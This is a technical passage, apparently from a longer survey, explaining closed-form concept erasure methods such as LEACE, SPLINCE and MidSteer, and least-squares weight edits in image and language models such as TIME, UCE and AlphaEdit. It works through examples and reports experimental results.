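Many matrices satisfy $A\delta=0$. LEACE chooses the one that moves the data least, in three steps.

1. **Whiten.** Multiply the centred data by $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Every direction now has variance 1, and different directions are uncorrelated. The covariance with the label becomes $W\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$.
2. **Project.** Find the part of each whitened vector that lies in the span of $W\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. Call the orthogonal projection onto that span $\Pi$.
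3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply this part by $W^{-1}$ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract it from the original vector.

Together the steps give

$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

If some directions have no variance, so that $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.

In the example, $W$ halves the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so the whitened label direction is $(0.5,\,1)$. Projecting onto it and unwhitening produces

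$$W^{-1}\Pi W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

LEACE thus subtracts $(1,1)(0.2\,x_1+0.8\,x_2)$ from every vector. The squared length of $(1,1)$ is 2 and the variance of $0.2\,x_1+0.8\,x_2$ is $0.04\times4+0.64\times1=0.8$, so the expected squared change is 1.6. The orthogonal projection subtracts $(1,1)(0.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2)$ instead, and the same calculation gives 2.5.

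No linear eraser does better. Any linear eraser of a two-valued label can be written as $x-Bx$, with $B\delta=\delta$. Row $b_i$ of $B$ changes coordinate $i$ by $b_i\cdot x$, which gives a mean squared error of $b_i^\top\Sigma\,b_i$, and the only restriction on that row is $b_i\cdot\delta=\delta_i$. The error is smallest when $b_i$ is $\delta_i$ times the vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta/(\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta)$, which here is $(0.2,\,0.8)$. Each row's error is minimized separately, so the same map remains the best if an editor decides that errors in some coordinates matter more than errors in others.

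The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the least-squares classifier's direction $w$. The three methods can therefore be written side by side:

$$\text{INLP: } x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w,\qquad\text{orthogonal: } x-\frac{\delta\cdot x}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad\text{LEACE: } x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta.$$

LEACE moves vectors along $\delta$, the difference between the means, by an amount that the classifier determines. Like other oblique projections, it can lengthen vectors. When the researchers applied it at every layer of large language models, the activations of some models grew without limit at certain layers. They stopped this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. The mixture still guards the label, because both matrices send $\delta$ to zero.

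### When the label is available at run time

LEACE needs labels only while someone computes the map. If each new vector also arrives with its label, a smaller change is possible. The research group EleutherAI, where LEACE was developed, calls this version Oracle LEACE. It predicts $X$ from $Z$ by least squares and subtracts the prediction, apart from a constant that keeps the overall mean in place:

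$$X'=X-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)^{-1}\big(Z-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

For a label of 0 or 1, this reduces to $X+(p-Z)\,\delta$. When the classes are equally common, the formula adds half of $\delta$ to every vector in one class and subtracts half from every vector in the other. In the example, every vector moves by $(0.5,\,0.5)$ or its negative, so the squared change is 0.5.

The drawback is that the shift depends on the label, so it can add information about the label to the data. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values and its mean is 0.5 higher in one class. Oracle LEACE lowers that class by 0.25 and raises the other by 0.25. The means now agree, but the fractional part identifies the class without error. Similarly, in EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the label better than networks trained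 on the original data. Plain LEACE cannot add such information, because it applies the same function to every vector. An edit to the stored weights of an image model cannot use the oracle version, since prompts come without labels.

### Keeping a second label

LEACE minimises the average change without regard to what the changed directions are for. Holstege and colleagues add a requirement. Let $Y$ be a label for a task that should still work. Their method, SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, finds the matrix $A$ with the smallest expected squared change such that

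$$A\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

This is the statistical version of erasing a target concept while keeping another fixed, using covariances instead of embeddings. The solution again whitens, projects and unwhitens, but the projection is now oblique.

Suppose the task label in the example covaries with $X$ along $(1,0)$. LEACE would map $(1,0)$ to $(0.8,\,-0.2)$. SPLINCE must map $(1,1)$ to zero and keep $(1,0)$ unchanged, so it subtracts $(1,1)\,x_2$, and the expected squared change rises from 1.6 with LEACE to 2.

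| Edit in the example | What it subtracts from $x$ | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | all of $x$ | 5 |
| Orthogonal projection | $(1,1)(0.5\,x_1+0.5\,x_2)$ | 2.5 |
| SPLINCE, keeping $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)\,x_2$ | 2 |
| LEACE | $(1,1)(0.2\,x_1+0.8\,x_2)$ | 1.6 |
| Oracle LEACE | the mean of the vector's own class | 0.5 |

LEACE preserves a task direction only if it is at right angles to $(1,1)$ after whitening. In the example, LEACE keeps $(4,\,-1)$ unchanged but turns $(1,\,-1)$, which is at right angles to $(1,1)$ only before whitening, into $(1.6,\,-0.4)$.

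As with embeddings, no solution exists when the spans of $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$ share a direction. For two-valued labels, this means that the two covariances are parallel. When they are nearly parallel, the solution changes the data a lot. If the task direction in the example were $(1,\,0.9)$, the expected squared change would be 848, compared with a total variance of 5 in the data.

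Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, address the overlap before erasing anything. They transform the representations so that removing the unwanted concept harms the task less, and then apply an existing eraser. The transformation requires iterative optimisation, so the full procedure is no longer closed-form. Averaged over datasets and erasers, it raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by about 22 percentage points, at a similar level of leakage.

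Exact guardedness also requires removing even weak associations. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four features whose correlations with the material to be erased are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. An exact linear eraser deletes all four. The paper's method removes only directions whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold, so it can keep the last two features, but the data are then no longer guarded.

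### Steering and switching

Many researchers control generative models by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting one, as it generates output. The vector is usually the difference between the average activation with a concept and the average without it. To erase the concept, they scale this difference to a unit vector $s$ and replace each activation $h$ with $h-(s\cdot h)\,s$.

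Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that the steering formula is the same as LEACE when the data have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. Whitening changes nothing on such data, so LEACE's three steps reduce to a single orthogonal projection. On other data, the steering formula still sends $\delta$ to zero, so it still guards the label by the theorem above, but it is no longer the smallest possible change. In the two-dimensional example, it is the orthogonal projection with a change of 2.5.

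Gaintseva and colleagues also treat the problem of exchanging one concept for another. Instead of setting the covariance with the label to zero, their method LEACE-Switch reverses its sign:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(AX+b,\,Z)=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z).$$

The smallest change that achieves this subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts. In the example, it swaps the class means $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.5)$, and the expected squared change is 6.4, four times that of LEACE. The derivation assumes that every example belongs either to the concept or to its complement. The exchange also goes both ways, which is a problem for someone redirecting "golf ball" to the anchor "sphere", because prompts for spheres would then tend to produce golf balls.

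MidSteer, the more general method, drops both conditions. It uses separate indicators for the concept being replaced and its replacement. These need not cover the whole dataset, and the change can go in one direction only. Gaintseva and colleagues report that MidSteer switches concepts more reliably than plain steering in language models and image diffusion models. As with LEACE, the guarantee still concerns covariances between activations and labels.

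### Leakage within task groups

A label can be guarded over a whole dataset and still be easy to predict in part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender might be guarded over a set of biographies but remain predictable among the nurses. As a partial remedy, they trained each INLP classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession.

The biography experiment in *LEACE* measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true profession. Erasing gender from the embeddings with LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158, although those embeddings were guarded for gender.

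*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the task and the erased attribute are associated. Let $Y$ be a two-valued task label, $q$ the share of examples with $Y=1$, $\mu_y$ the mean of $X$ in task group $y$, $\rho_y$ the share of that group with $Z=1$, and $c_y$ the covariance of $X$ with $Z$ inside the group. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

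Global guardedness makes the left side zero. If the attribute is more common in one task group ($\rho_1\ne\rho_0$) and the groups still have different means ($\mu_1\ne\mu_0$), the last term is nonzero. The covariances within the groups must cancel it, so at least one of them is nonzero.

For example, suppose that a linear score averages 1 for patients with a disease and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a chest tube. Suppose also that 80% of patients with a tube have the disease, against 20% of those without. The average score is then 0.8 with a tube and 0.2 without, so the score violates global guardedness. Lowering the score of every patient with a tube by 0.6 cancels this difference, but patients with a tube then average 0.6 less than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. The score is also a worse test for the disease, because sick patients with a tube now average only 0.4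 more than healthy patients without one, down from 1.

SPLINCE also has this limitation, since it preserves the difference between the task means by design. So does nonlinear erasure. If the task and the attribute are associated, anyone who knows the task label can learn something about the attribute from any representation that is fully independent of the attribute but still informative about the task. Leakage can occur even when the two labels are independent. For example, if $Y$ and $Z$ are separate coin tosses and $X$ records only whether they agree, $X$ alone gives no information about $Z$, but $X$ and $Y$ together determine it.

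*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured the effect on 19,237 chest radiographs from one hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers computed embeddings with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. They fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second set to detect the tube, and tested them on a third. They scored every predictor by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance.

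| | Original | LEACE | Erasure within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker sees only the embedding | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, strongest attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within diagnosis groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

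A linear classifier for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem requires. An attacker who saw only new embeddings scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. An auditor who made only these two comparisons would have passed the data, but an attacker still scored 0.771 within diagnosis groups.

Most of that figure comes from nonlinear prediction, not from the linear leakage that the theorem makes unavoidable. When the researchers fitted LEACE directly on the embeddings to be released, which removes sampling error, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored only 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups, so the unavoidable leakage was small but real in this case. The theorem had a greater effect on usefulness, as LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax classifier's score by 0.176.

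The last column of the table shows TC-LEACE, a variant that removes the within-group covariances $c_0$ and $c_1$ but keeps the association between the groups. It deletes at most two directions and does not guarantee global guardedness. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the lost task performance and did not change the strongest attacker's performance. The evidence is limited because only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax.

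A second experiment used photographs of celebrities, 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones, and four general-purpose image encoders. After LEACE, the strongest attackers averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 within task groups, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original above-chance leakage remained. TC-LEACE reduced the damage to task performance mainly for strongly associated pairs. Over all pairs, the improvement did not pass the significance test the researchers had fixed in advance.

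The identity for $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$ also applies to prompts. If most of the golf-ball prompts mention grass and most of the other prompts do not, a global eraser will weaken "grass" along with "golf ball", and the golf-ball concept may still be detectable among the prompts that mention grass.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Linear guardedness is exact only on the data used to compute the map. On new data, a difference between the class means remains, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that its squared size, measured after whitening, grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. On the celebrity photographs, linear attackers given new embeddings scored between 0.538 and 0.554 instead of 0.5. An eraser fitted to fifty prompts in 768 dimensions therefore gives little assurance about new prompts.

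The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, so neither the neural network that recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP nor the attackers on the photographs contradict the theory. Kernel methods extend erasure to some nonlinear predictors, but a map fitted for one kernel does not generalise well to others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

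This is a serious gap for a generative model, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. Suppose that one class takes the values $1$ and $-1$ equally often, and the other takes $3$ and $-3$ equally often. Both means are zero. Neural networks commonly replace negative numbers with zero, which changes the means to 0.5 and 1.5. A linear predictor in the next layer can then use this difference to predict the label.

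*LEACE* addresses this with concept scrubbing, which erases the label at every layer. Each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, so the procedure fits the layers' maps in order, each on activations already edited at the earlier layers. Scrubbing word classes from the language model LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on the directions that scrubbing deleted. Scrubbing with SAL, an orthogonal projection, raised the error to 3.24.

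These numbers measure how well the model predicts text, not whether a chosen concept has disappeared from its output. *LEACE* calls for tests of behaviour on narrower concepts. For images, too, matching the average prompt embeddings for golf balls and for other things doesn't show that the model has stopped drawing golf balls, because each picture depends on the embeddings of one prompt.

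## How does a least-squares edit rewrite the weights, and why do other concepts move?

People erasing a concept from an image model usually start with a few phrases, such as "golf ball" and "sphere", rather than labelled data, and use a least-squares formula to compute new key and value matrices from them. Orgad and colleagues introduced the formula to text-to-image models in Text-to-Image Model Editing (TIME). Gandikota and colleagues extended it in Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which later work on closed-form erasure often uses as a baseline.

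### TIME: a new output and a penalty on change

Orgad and colleagues designed TIME to change what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. Stable Diffusion draws red roses unless told otherwise. To make roses blue by default, an editor supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each token's embedding $c_i$ in the source prompt with the embedding $c_i^*$ of the same token in the destination prompt. The token "blue" has no partner and drops out, but the text encoder has already mixed its meaning into the embedding of "roses". The new matrix should give $c_i$ the output that the old matrix gave $c_i^*$, so TIME minimises

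$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2.$$

The last squared norm, called the ridge term, is the sum of the squared entries of $W-W_0$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. To erase a concept with the same formula, an editor uses the anchor's embedding as $c_i^*$.

For a single target $c$ and anchor $a$, let $b=W_0(a-c)$ be the intended change in the output. The solution, derived below, moves the output for any embedding $x$ by

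$$\frac{c\cdot x}{c\cdot c+\lambda}\;b.$$

In the earlier three-dimensional example, with $c=(0.8,0.6,0)$, $p=(1,0,0)$ and the identity as $W_0$, a ridge of $\lambda=0.1$ moves the target $c$ by $0.91b$ and $p$ by $0.73b$. Their ratio is 0.8, the cosine between $c$ and $p$, for every value of $\lambda$. A larger ridge weakens the edit by the same factor for all concepts, so it can't make the edit more selective.

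Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 edits, such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog". Each edit came with five related prompts that should change too ("a puppy") and five nearby prompts that should not ("a cat"). CLIP classified 69% of the images from related prompts as having the new attribute, up from 12% before the edit. It classified 68% of the images from nearby prompts as having their old appearance, down from 90%.

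In eight further edits, raising the ridge penalty $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10,000 cut the success rate on related prompts from 67.8% to 49.3%, while the rate on nearby prompts hardly moved, from 65.4% to 66.5%. The rate on nearby prompts was clearly better only at 100,000, where it reached 74.5%, but the rate on related prompts had by then fallen to 33.1%. Eight edits are a small sample, but this is roughly the pattern to expect from a penalty that scales the edit's effect on the target and its neighbours together.

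### UCE: a list of concepts to preserve

Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes doctors female and has the same effect on teachers. Their remedy is to name the concepts that should stay as they were. Let $E$ be the set of targets, $P$ the set of preserved concepts, and $v_i^*$ the output wanted for target $c_i$. For erasure, $v_i^*$ is the old output for the anchor. UCE minimises

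$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2.$$

It helps to carry TIME's ridge term along, since $\lambda=0$ recovers this objective. The derivative of $\lVert Wc-v\rVert^2$ with respect to $W$ is $2(Wc-v)c^\top$. Setting the derivative of the whole sum to zero and dividing by 2 gives

$$\sum_{i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}(W-W_0)c_jc_j^\top+\lambda(W-W_0)=0.$$

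Now collect the terms that multiply $W$ in one matrix,

$$N=\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top+\lambda I.$$

If $N$ has an inverse, the solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top+\lambda W_0\Big)N^{-1}.$$

The objective is convex, so this is its minimum. With no preserved concepts, the formula is TIME's.

Subtracting $W_0$ makes the result easier to read. With $b_i=v_i^*-W_0c_i$ for the intended change to target $i$,

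$$\Delta W=\sum_{i\in E}b_i\,c_i^\top N^{-1}.$$

The preserved concepts appear only inside $N$, so they affect which inputs cause outputs to move, but not the directions $b_i$ in which outputs can move. Gandikota and colleagues show that MEMIT, a method for changing many facts stored in a language model, uses the same formula. MEMIT protects a broad sample of the model's inputs, while UCE protects a chosen list.

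### One target moves every concept along one line

With a single target, the sum has one term, and $\Delta W=b\,w^\top$, where $w=N^{-1}c$. This matrix has rank one, and it moves the output for any embedding $x$ by $(w\cdot x)\,b$. Every concept's output therefore moves along the same line, and $w\cdot x$ determines how far it moves and whether it moves toward $b$ or $-b$.

For erasure, $b=W_0(a-c)$, so the edited matrix gives

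$$Wx=W_0\big(x+(w\cdot x)(a-c)\big).$$

The edited layer therefore processes a prompt for a tow truck as if a little of "anchor minus garbage truck" had been added to its embedding. The vector $w$ depends only on the embeddings and the ridge, so the amount added is the same for keys and values and in every edited layer. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant, LOCOEDIT, that edits only the layers and heads most responsible for the target. By this formula, LOCOEDIT limits where neighbouring concepts shift, but not the fraction by which they shift in the layers it edits.

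Zhang and colleagues turn the same observation into a theorem about damage. Assume that $N$ is invertible and define a reweighted inner product, $\langle x,y\rangle_N=x^\top N^{-1}y$. Their theorem is that if

$$\langle c,p\rangle_N\ge\kappa\,\langle c,c\rangle_N$$

for some $\kappa>0$, then $\lVert\Delta W p\rVert\ge\kappa\lVert\Delta W c\rVert$. The proof takes two lines. Since $\Delta W=b\,c^\top N^{-1}$,

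$$\Delta W c=\langle c,c\rangle_N\,b,\qquad \Delta W p=\langle c,p\rangle_N\,b,$$

and dividing the lengths gives

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta Wp\rVert}{\lVert\Delta Wc\rVert}=\frac{|\langle c,p\rangle_N|}{\langle c,c\rangle_N}\ge\kappa.$$

The middle expression is exact, so it gives more information than the bound. It also covers negative overlaps, where the preserved concept moves away from the anchor. The proof doesn't use the fact that $p$ is on the preserved list, so the result also holds for unlisted concepts.

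The theorem's overlap is an ordinary inner product between embeddings multiplied by $N^{-1/2}$, a rescaling similar to whitening in LEACE. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.8 can have a reweighted overlap of zero, depending on the rest of the list and on the ridge.

### When a preserved concept stays put

Suppose an editor preserves both $p$ and $q=(0,1,0)$ in the example, without a ridge. The target is then a combination of the preserved concepts, $c=0.8\,p+0.6\,q$. All three embeddings lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, where $N=I+cc^\top$. Since $(I+cc^\top)c=2c$, we get $w=c/2=(0.4,\,0.3,\,0)$. The target moves by $0.5b$, $p$ by $0.4b$ and $q$ by $0.3b$.

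The least-squares solution is a compromise between erasing the target and preserving its neighbours, since no linear map can do both completely. Erasing the target completely by moving $p$ and $q$ along the target's direction would give a squared preservation error of $0.64+0.36=1$, in units of $\lVert b\rVert^2$. Making no edit would give an erasure error of 1. The least-squares solution has a total error of $0.25+0.16+0.09=0.5$. Giving preservation more weight doesn't change how far the neighbours move relative to the target. If the preserved terms count ten times as much, the target moves by $0.09b$ and $p$ by $0.07b$, still in the ratio 0.8.

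Now remove $q$ from the list, so that only $p$ is preserved, and add a ridge of 0.1. In the first two coordinates,

$$N=\begin{pmatrix}1.74&0.48\\0.48&0.46\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=N^{-1}c=(0.14,\,1.16).$$

The target moves by $0.81b$ and $p$ by $0.14b$.

Without the ridge, $p$ does not move. Suppose the target lies outside the span of the preserved concepts, and let $c_\perp$ be the part of it at right angles to that span. Set $w=c_\perp/(c_\perp\cdot c_\perp)$. This vector has inner product 0 with every preserved embedding and 1 with the target, so $Nw=c\,(c\cdot w)=c$. The edit with this $w$ moves the target by exactly $b$ and leaves every preserved concept unchanged, so both terms of the objective are zero, the lowest possible value. In the example, $w=(0,\,1.67,\,0)$.

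When the listed embeddings don't span the whole space, $N$ has no inverse and many matrices reach zero error. The one described here is called the minimum-norm solution because it makes the smallest total change to the weights. A pseudoinverse gives this solution, and the ridge solution approaches it as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

| Edit in the example | Target $c$ moves by | $p$ moves by | $q$ moves by |
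|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, ridge 0.1, nothing preserved | $0.91b$ | $0.73b$ | $0.55b$ |
| $p$ preserved, no ridge | $1.00b$ | $0$ | $1.67b$ |
| $p$ preserved, ridge 0.1 | $0.81b$ | $0.14b$ | $1.16b$ |
| $p$ preserved, ridge 1 | $0.40b$ | $0.24b$ | $0.36b$ |
| $p$ and $q$ preserved, no ridge | $0.50b$ | $0.40b$ | $0.30b$ |

Zhang and colleagues explain the damage to preserved concepts by comparing UCE to a regression line, which minimises the total error without passing through every point. The comparison is apt only when there are more points than the line can fit. A line can pass exactly through any two points with different horizontal positions, and it misses only if a third point is out of line with them or a penalty flattens its slope. Likewise, preserved concepts move because of the ridge penalty or because the target is a linear combination of the preserved concepts, not because of least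 squares itself.

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that weighted least squares inherently puts a nonzero lower bound on the preservation error. This can't be true without further conditions, because the preservation error in the second row of the table is zero. It does hold for the third and fifth rows.

The exact edit in the second row deletes $c$ and holds $p$ fixed, but the last column shows that it moves an unlisted $q$ 1.67 times as far as the target. An oblique projection needs this same stretching to do both. A ridge of 0.1 reduces the movement of $q$ to 1.16, but it also moves $p$ and erases less. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which restates UCE with a ridge, says the ridge helps preservation and guarantees that the formula's inverse exists. In the example, the ridge preserves the unlisted concept better and the listed one worse.

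### How large is the ridge in practice?

The main formula that Gandikota and colleagues print has no ridge. Their appendix notes that $N$ must have full rank before anyone can invert it, and that a short preserved list may not supply enough independent directions. Their remedy is to add one preserved vector $e_j$ along each coordinate axis of the embedding space. But

$$\sum_j\lVert We_j-W_0e_j\rVert^2=\lVert W-W_0\rVert_F^2,$$

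so the extra vectors amount to a ridge term with $\lambda=1$. Gandikota (2024), in *Unified Concept Editing*, the supplement to the published conference paper, keeps this step.

Vision Unlearning, a library that adapts the original UCE code, has separate settings for the weights of the erasure, preservation and ridge terms. RamailoTech's *Train Config*, a third-party settings file, sets them to 1, 0.1 and 0.1, though other users may choose differently.

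For a single preserved concept it is easy to work out what such numbers do. Let all embeddings have squared length $L$, let $\rho$ be the cosine between target and preserved concept, and let $\beta$ be the weight on preservation. If the settings multiply the corresponding terms of the objective, the preserved concept moves by the following fraction of the target's movement:

$$r=\frac{\rho\,\lambda}{\lambda+\beta L(1-\rho^2)}.$$

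The weight on erasure changes how far every concept moves, but it cancels out of the relative damage. Only the ratio of the ridge $\lambda$ to the preservation weight $\beta$ matters. The appendix sets both to 1 and RamailoTech sets both to 0.1, so they give the same relative damage, which is 59% at $\rho=0.8$ and $L=1$.

That figure is less alarming than it looks, because it assumes embeddings of length 1 and real ones are evidently much longer. With a single target of squared length 1, a ridge of 1,000 would cancel 99.9% of the edit, yet TIME still changed 57% of images for related prompts at that setting. TIME edits several embeddings at once, and their squared lengths add up in $N$, so the experiment doesn't give $L$ for one embedding, but the total must be in the thousands. If $L$ were 100, the fraction in the formula would fall from 59% to 2% at $\rho=0.8$, but would still be 33% at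 $\rho=0.99$. The ridge therefore matters much less for loosely related concepts than for near-duplicates of the target, which share all but a short part of its embedding.

The theorem assumes that $N$ is invertible, which a ridge guarantees, but Zhang and colleagues write UCE without one. A list of ten object names, with one vector each, spans at most ten of the 768 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings, so $N$ has no inverse and their formula for $W$ can't be evaluated as printed. A longer list can make $N$ invertible in two ways. If the preserved embeddings span the whole space on their own, the erasure is a compromise. If they span all but one dimension and the target supplies the last, the argument with $c_\perp$ applies, every preserved concept has a reweighted overlap of zero, and the theorem's condition fails for all of them. The theorem therefore describes damage that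 occurs when the preserved embeddings span the whole space or, once $N$ includes the extra coordinate vectors, damage from the ridge. The published version of UCE always includes those vectors, so Zhang and colleagues are right about the method as people use it.

Gandikota and colleagues specified no concepts to preserve when they erased objects such as garbage trucks. In those experiments, UCE reduces to TIME's formula, and each neighbour moves in proportion to its inner product with the target. Li and colleagues also compute the update for erasure alone, with a ridge of 1, and use the distance it moves another concept to estimate how much protection that concept needs.

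Dropping the ridge can cause problems. Orgad and colleagues found their formula numerically unstable below $\lambda=0.01$, because a computer then has to invert a nearly singular matrix. A pseudoinverse avoids this instability, but an exact fit still has to reproduce tiny differences between nearly identical embeddings, such as those of "roses" in "a photo of roses" and "a picture of roses". The ridge damps the edit most in the directions where the listed embeddings hardly vary.

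### Many targets

With several targets, the output for a concept $x$ moves by

$$\Delta W x=\sum_{i\in E}\langle c_i,x\rangle_N\,b_i,$$

and $\Delta W$ has a rank of at most the number of targets. Small movements can now add up or cancel, depending on the directions $b_i$. If all the targets go to one anchor, every $b_i$ contains the same vector $W_0a$, and positive overlaps push $x$ the same way each time.

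Suppose that 100 targets of length 1 are at right angles to one another and to a single shared anchor, with nothing preserved, no ridge and the identity as $W_0$. Another concept of length 1 has a cosine of only 0.05 with each target. Erasing one target moves this concept by 0.07. Erasing all 100 moves it by $5a-0.05\sum_i c_i$, which has length 5, so the result is mostly the anchor. If each target had its own anchor, at right angles to all the other vectors, the concept would move by only 0.7. An anchor that does little harm when one target is erased can therefore do much more when 100 targets share it. Real edits should be less extreme than this example, because painters' names are not at right angles to each other and much of what they share may already resemble "art".

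Gandikota and colleagues erased between 1 and 1,000 painters from a list of 1,000, preserving the rest each time. Because UCE weights targets and preserved concepts equally, $N$ is the same matrix for every split of the list, and the change for erasing 100 painters is exactly the sum of the changes for erasing each one. Image quality held until about 100 painters were erased and had collapsed by 500. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. Based on the algebra, another possible cause is the growing sum of displacements, which need not have much to do with art. The number of constraints never changed, so it can't explain the collapse by itself.

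The list still had more painters (1,000) than the embedding space has dimensions (768). If each painter contributes one embedding and there is no ridge, the fractions $\langle c_i,c_i\rangle_N$ over all the painters sum to the trace of $N^{-1}N$, which is at most 768. Erasing one painter alone therefore produces, on average over the list, at most 77% of the intended change, and the ridge lowers this further.

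A long preservation list can also protect concepts that are not on it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten painters and varied the number they preserved, the edit had almost no effect on 100 unlisted painters once the list reached 500. An unlisted painter's embedding presumably lies largely within the span of the 500 preserved embeddings, so an edit that is zero on that span is nearly zero for that painter. With 510 embeddings in 768 dimensions, the edit can still erase the ten exactly.

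TIME has no list of concepts to preserve, and when Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits at once, many images for nearby prompts changed too. The edits worked on 89% of images for the source prompts and 75% for related ones, but only 47% of images for nearby prompts kept their old appearance. Li and colleagues attribute similar trouble in UCE to growing conflict between erasure and preservation. Kumar and colleagues describe MACE as an extension of UCE to as many as 100 concepts. MACE is not training-free, because it trains a small adapter for each concept separately and uses a closed-form step only to merge the adapters.

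### Conflicting anchors

Anchors can also conflict. If an editor lists the same embedding twice with different anchors, least squares sends it to the average of the two outputs, which may not correspond to any sensible image. Near-duplicates such as "cassette player" and "tape player" can have their outputs averaged in almost the same way. For example, if two targets of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99 and their anchors are at right angles, an exact edit has to stretch the difference between the targets from length 0.14 to length 1.41. With a ridge of 0.1, the first target instead moves by $0.52\,b_1+0.43\,b_2$, so its new output is nearly an even blend of the two anchors. Giving near-duplicates the same anchor removes the conflict.

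Another problem arises when one erased concept is the anchor for another. Li and colleagues redirect the cartoon dog Snoopy to "dog". If someone erases "dog" in the same edit, the edit still maps Snoopy to the output that the original weights gave for "dog", so prompts for Snoopy may keep producing dogs. Erasing "dog" first and then computing Snoopy's new output from the edited weights would avoid this, but the second edit may disturb the first.

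Gandikota and colleagues encountered such disturbance when they balanced the numbers of men and women across 35 professions, so they edited in rounds. In each round they generate test images, measure the proportions with CLIP, and adjust the edit for every profession that is still unbalanced. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its goal, they add it to the list of concepts that later rounds preserve. The average deviation from equal numbers, as a fraction of the desired share, fell from 0.67 in the unedited model to 0.22. TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preservation term but without the rounds. The preservation term increased the deviation for some professions, from 0.58 to 0.79 for cleaners and from 0.40 to 0.76 for clerks.

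## What does it cost to hold chosen concepts exactly fixed?

A null-space constraint keeps the outputs for preserved concepts exactly fixed, whereas UCE only penalises changes to them. If the columns of $C$ are the preserved embeddings, the weight change must satisfy $\Delta W C=0$, and the edit is the best erasure that meets this condition.

### From facts to concepts

The constraint came to image editing from language models. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used it to change facts that a model has learned, such as the host city of the latest Olympic Games. The method edits a matrix in the model's feed-forward layers. This matrix maps a vector that encodes a subject and a relation ("the latest Olympic Games were held in") to one that encodes the answer ("Paris"). Changing the answer means making an input $k$ give a new output $v$. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit protects a broad sample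 of 100,000 other facts from Wikipedia, whose inputs form the columns of a matrix $K_0$.

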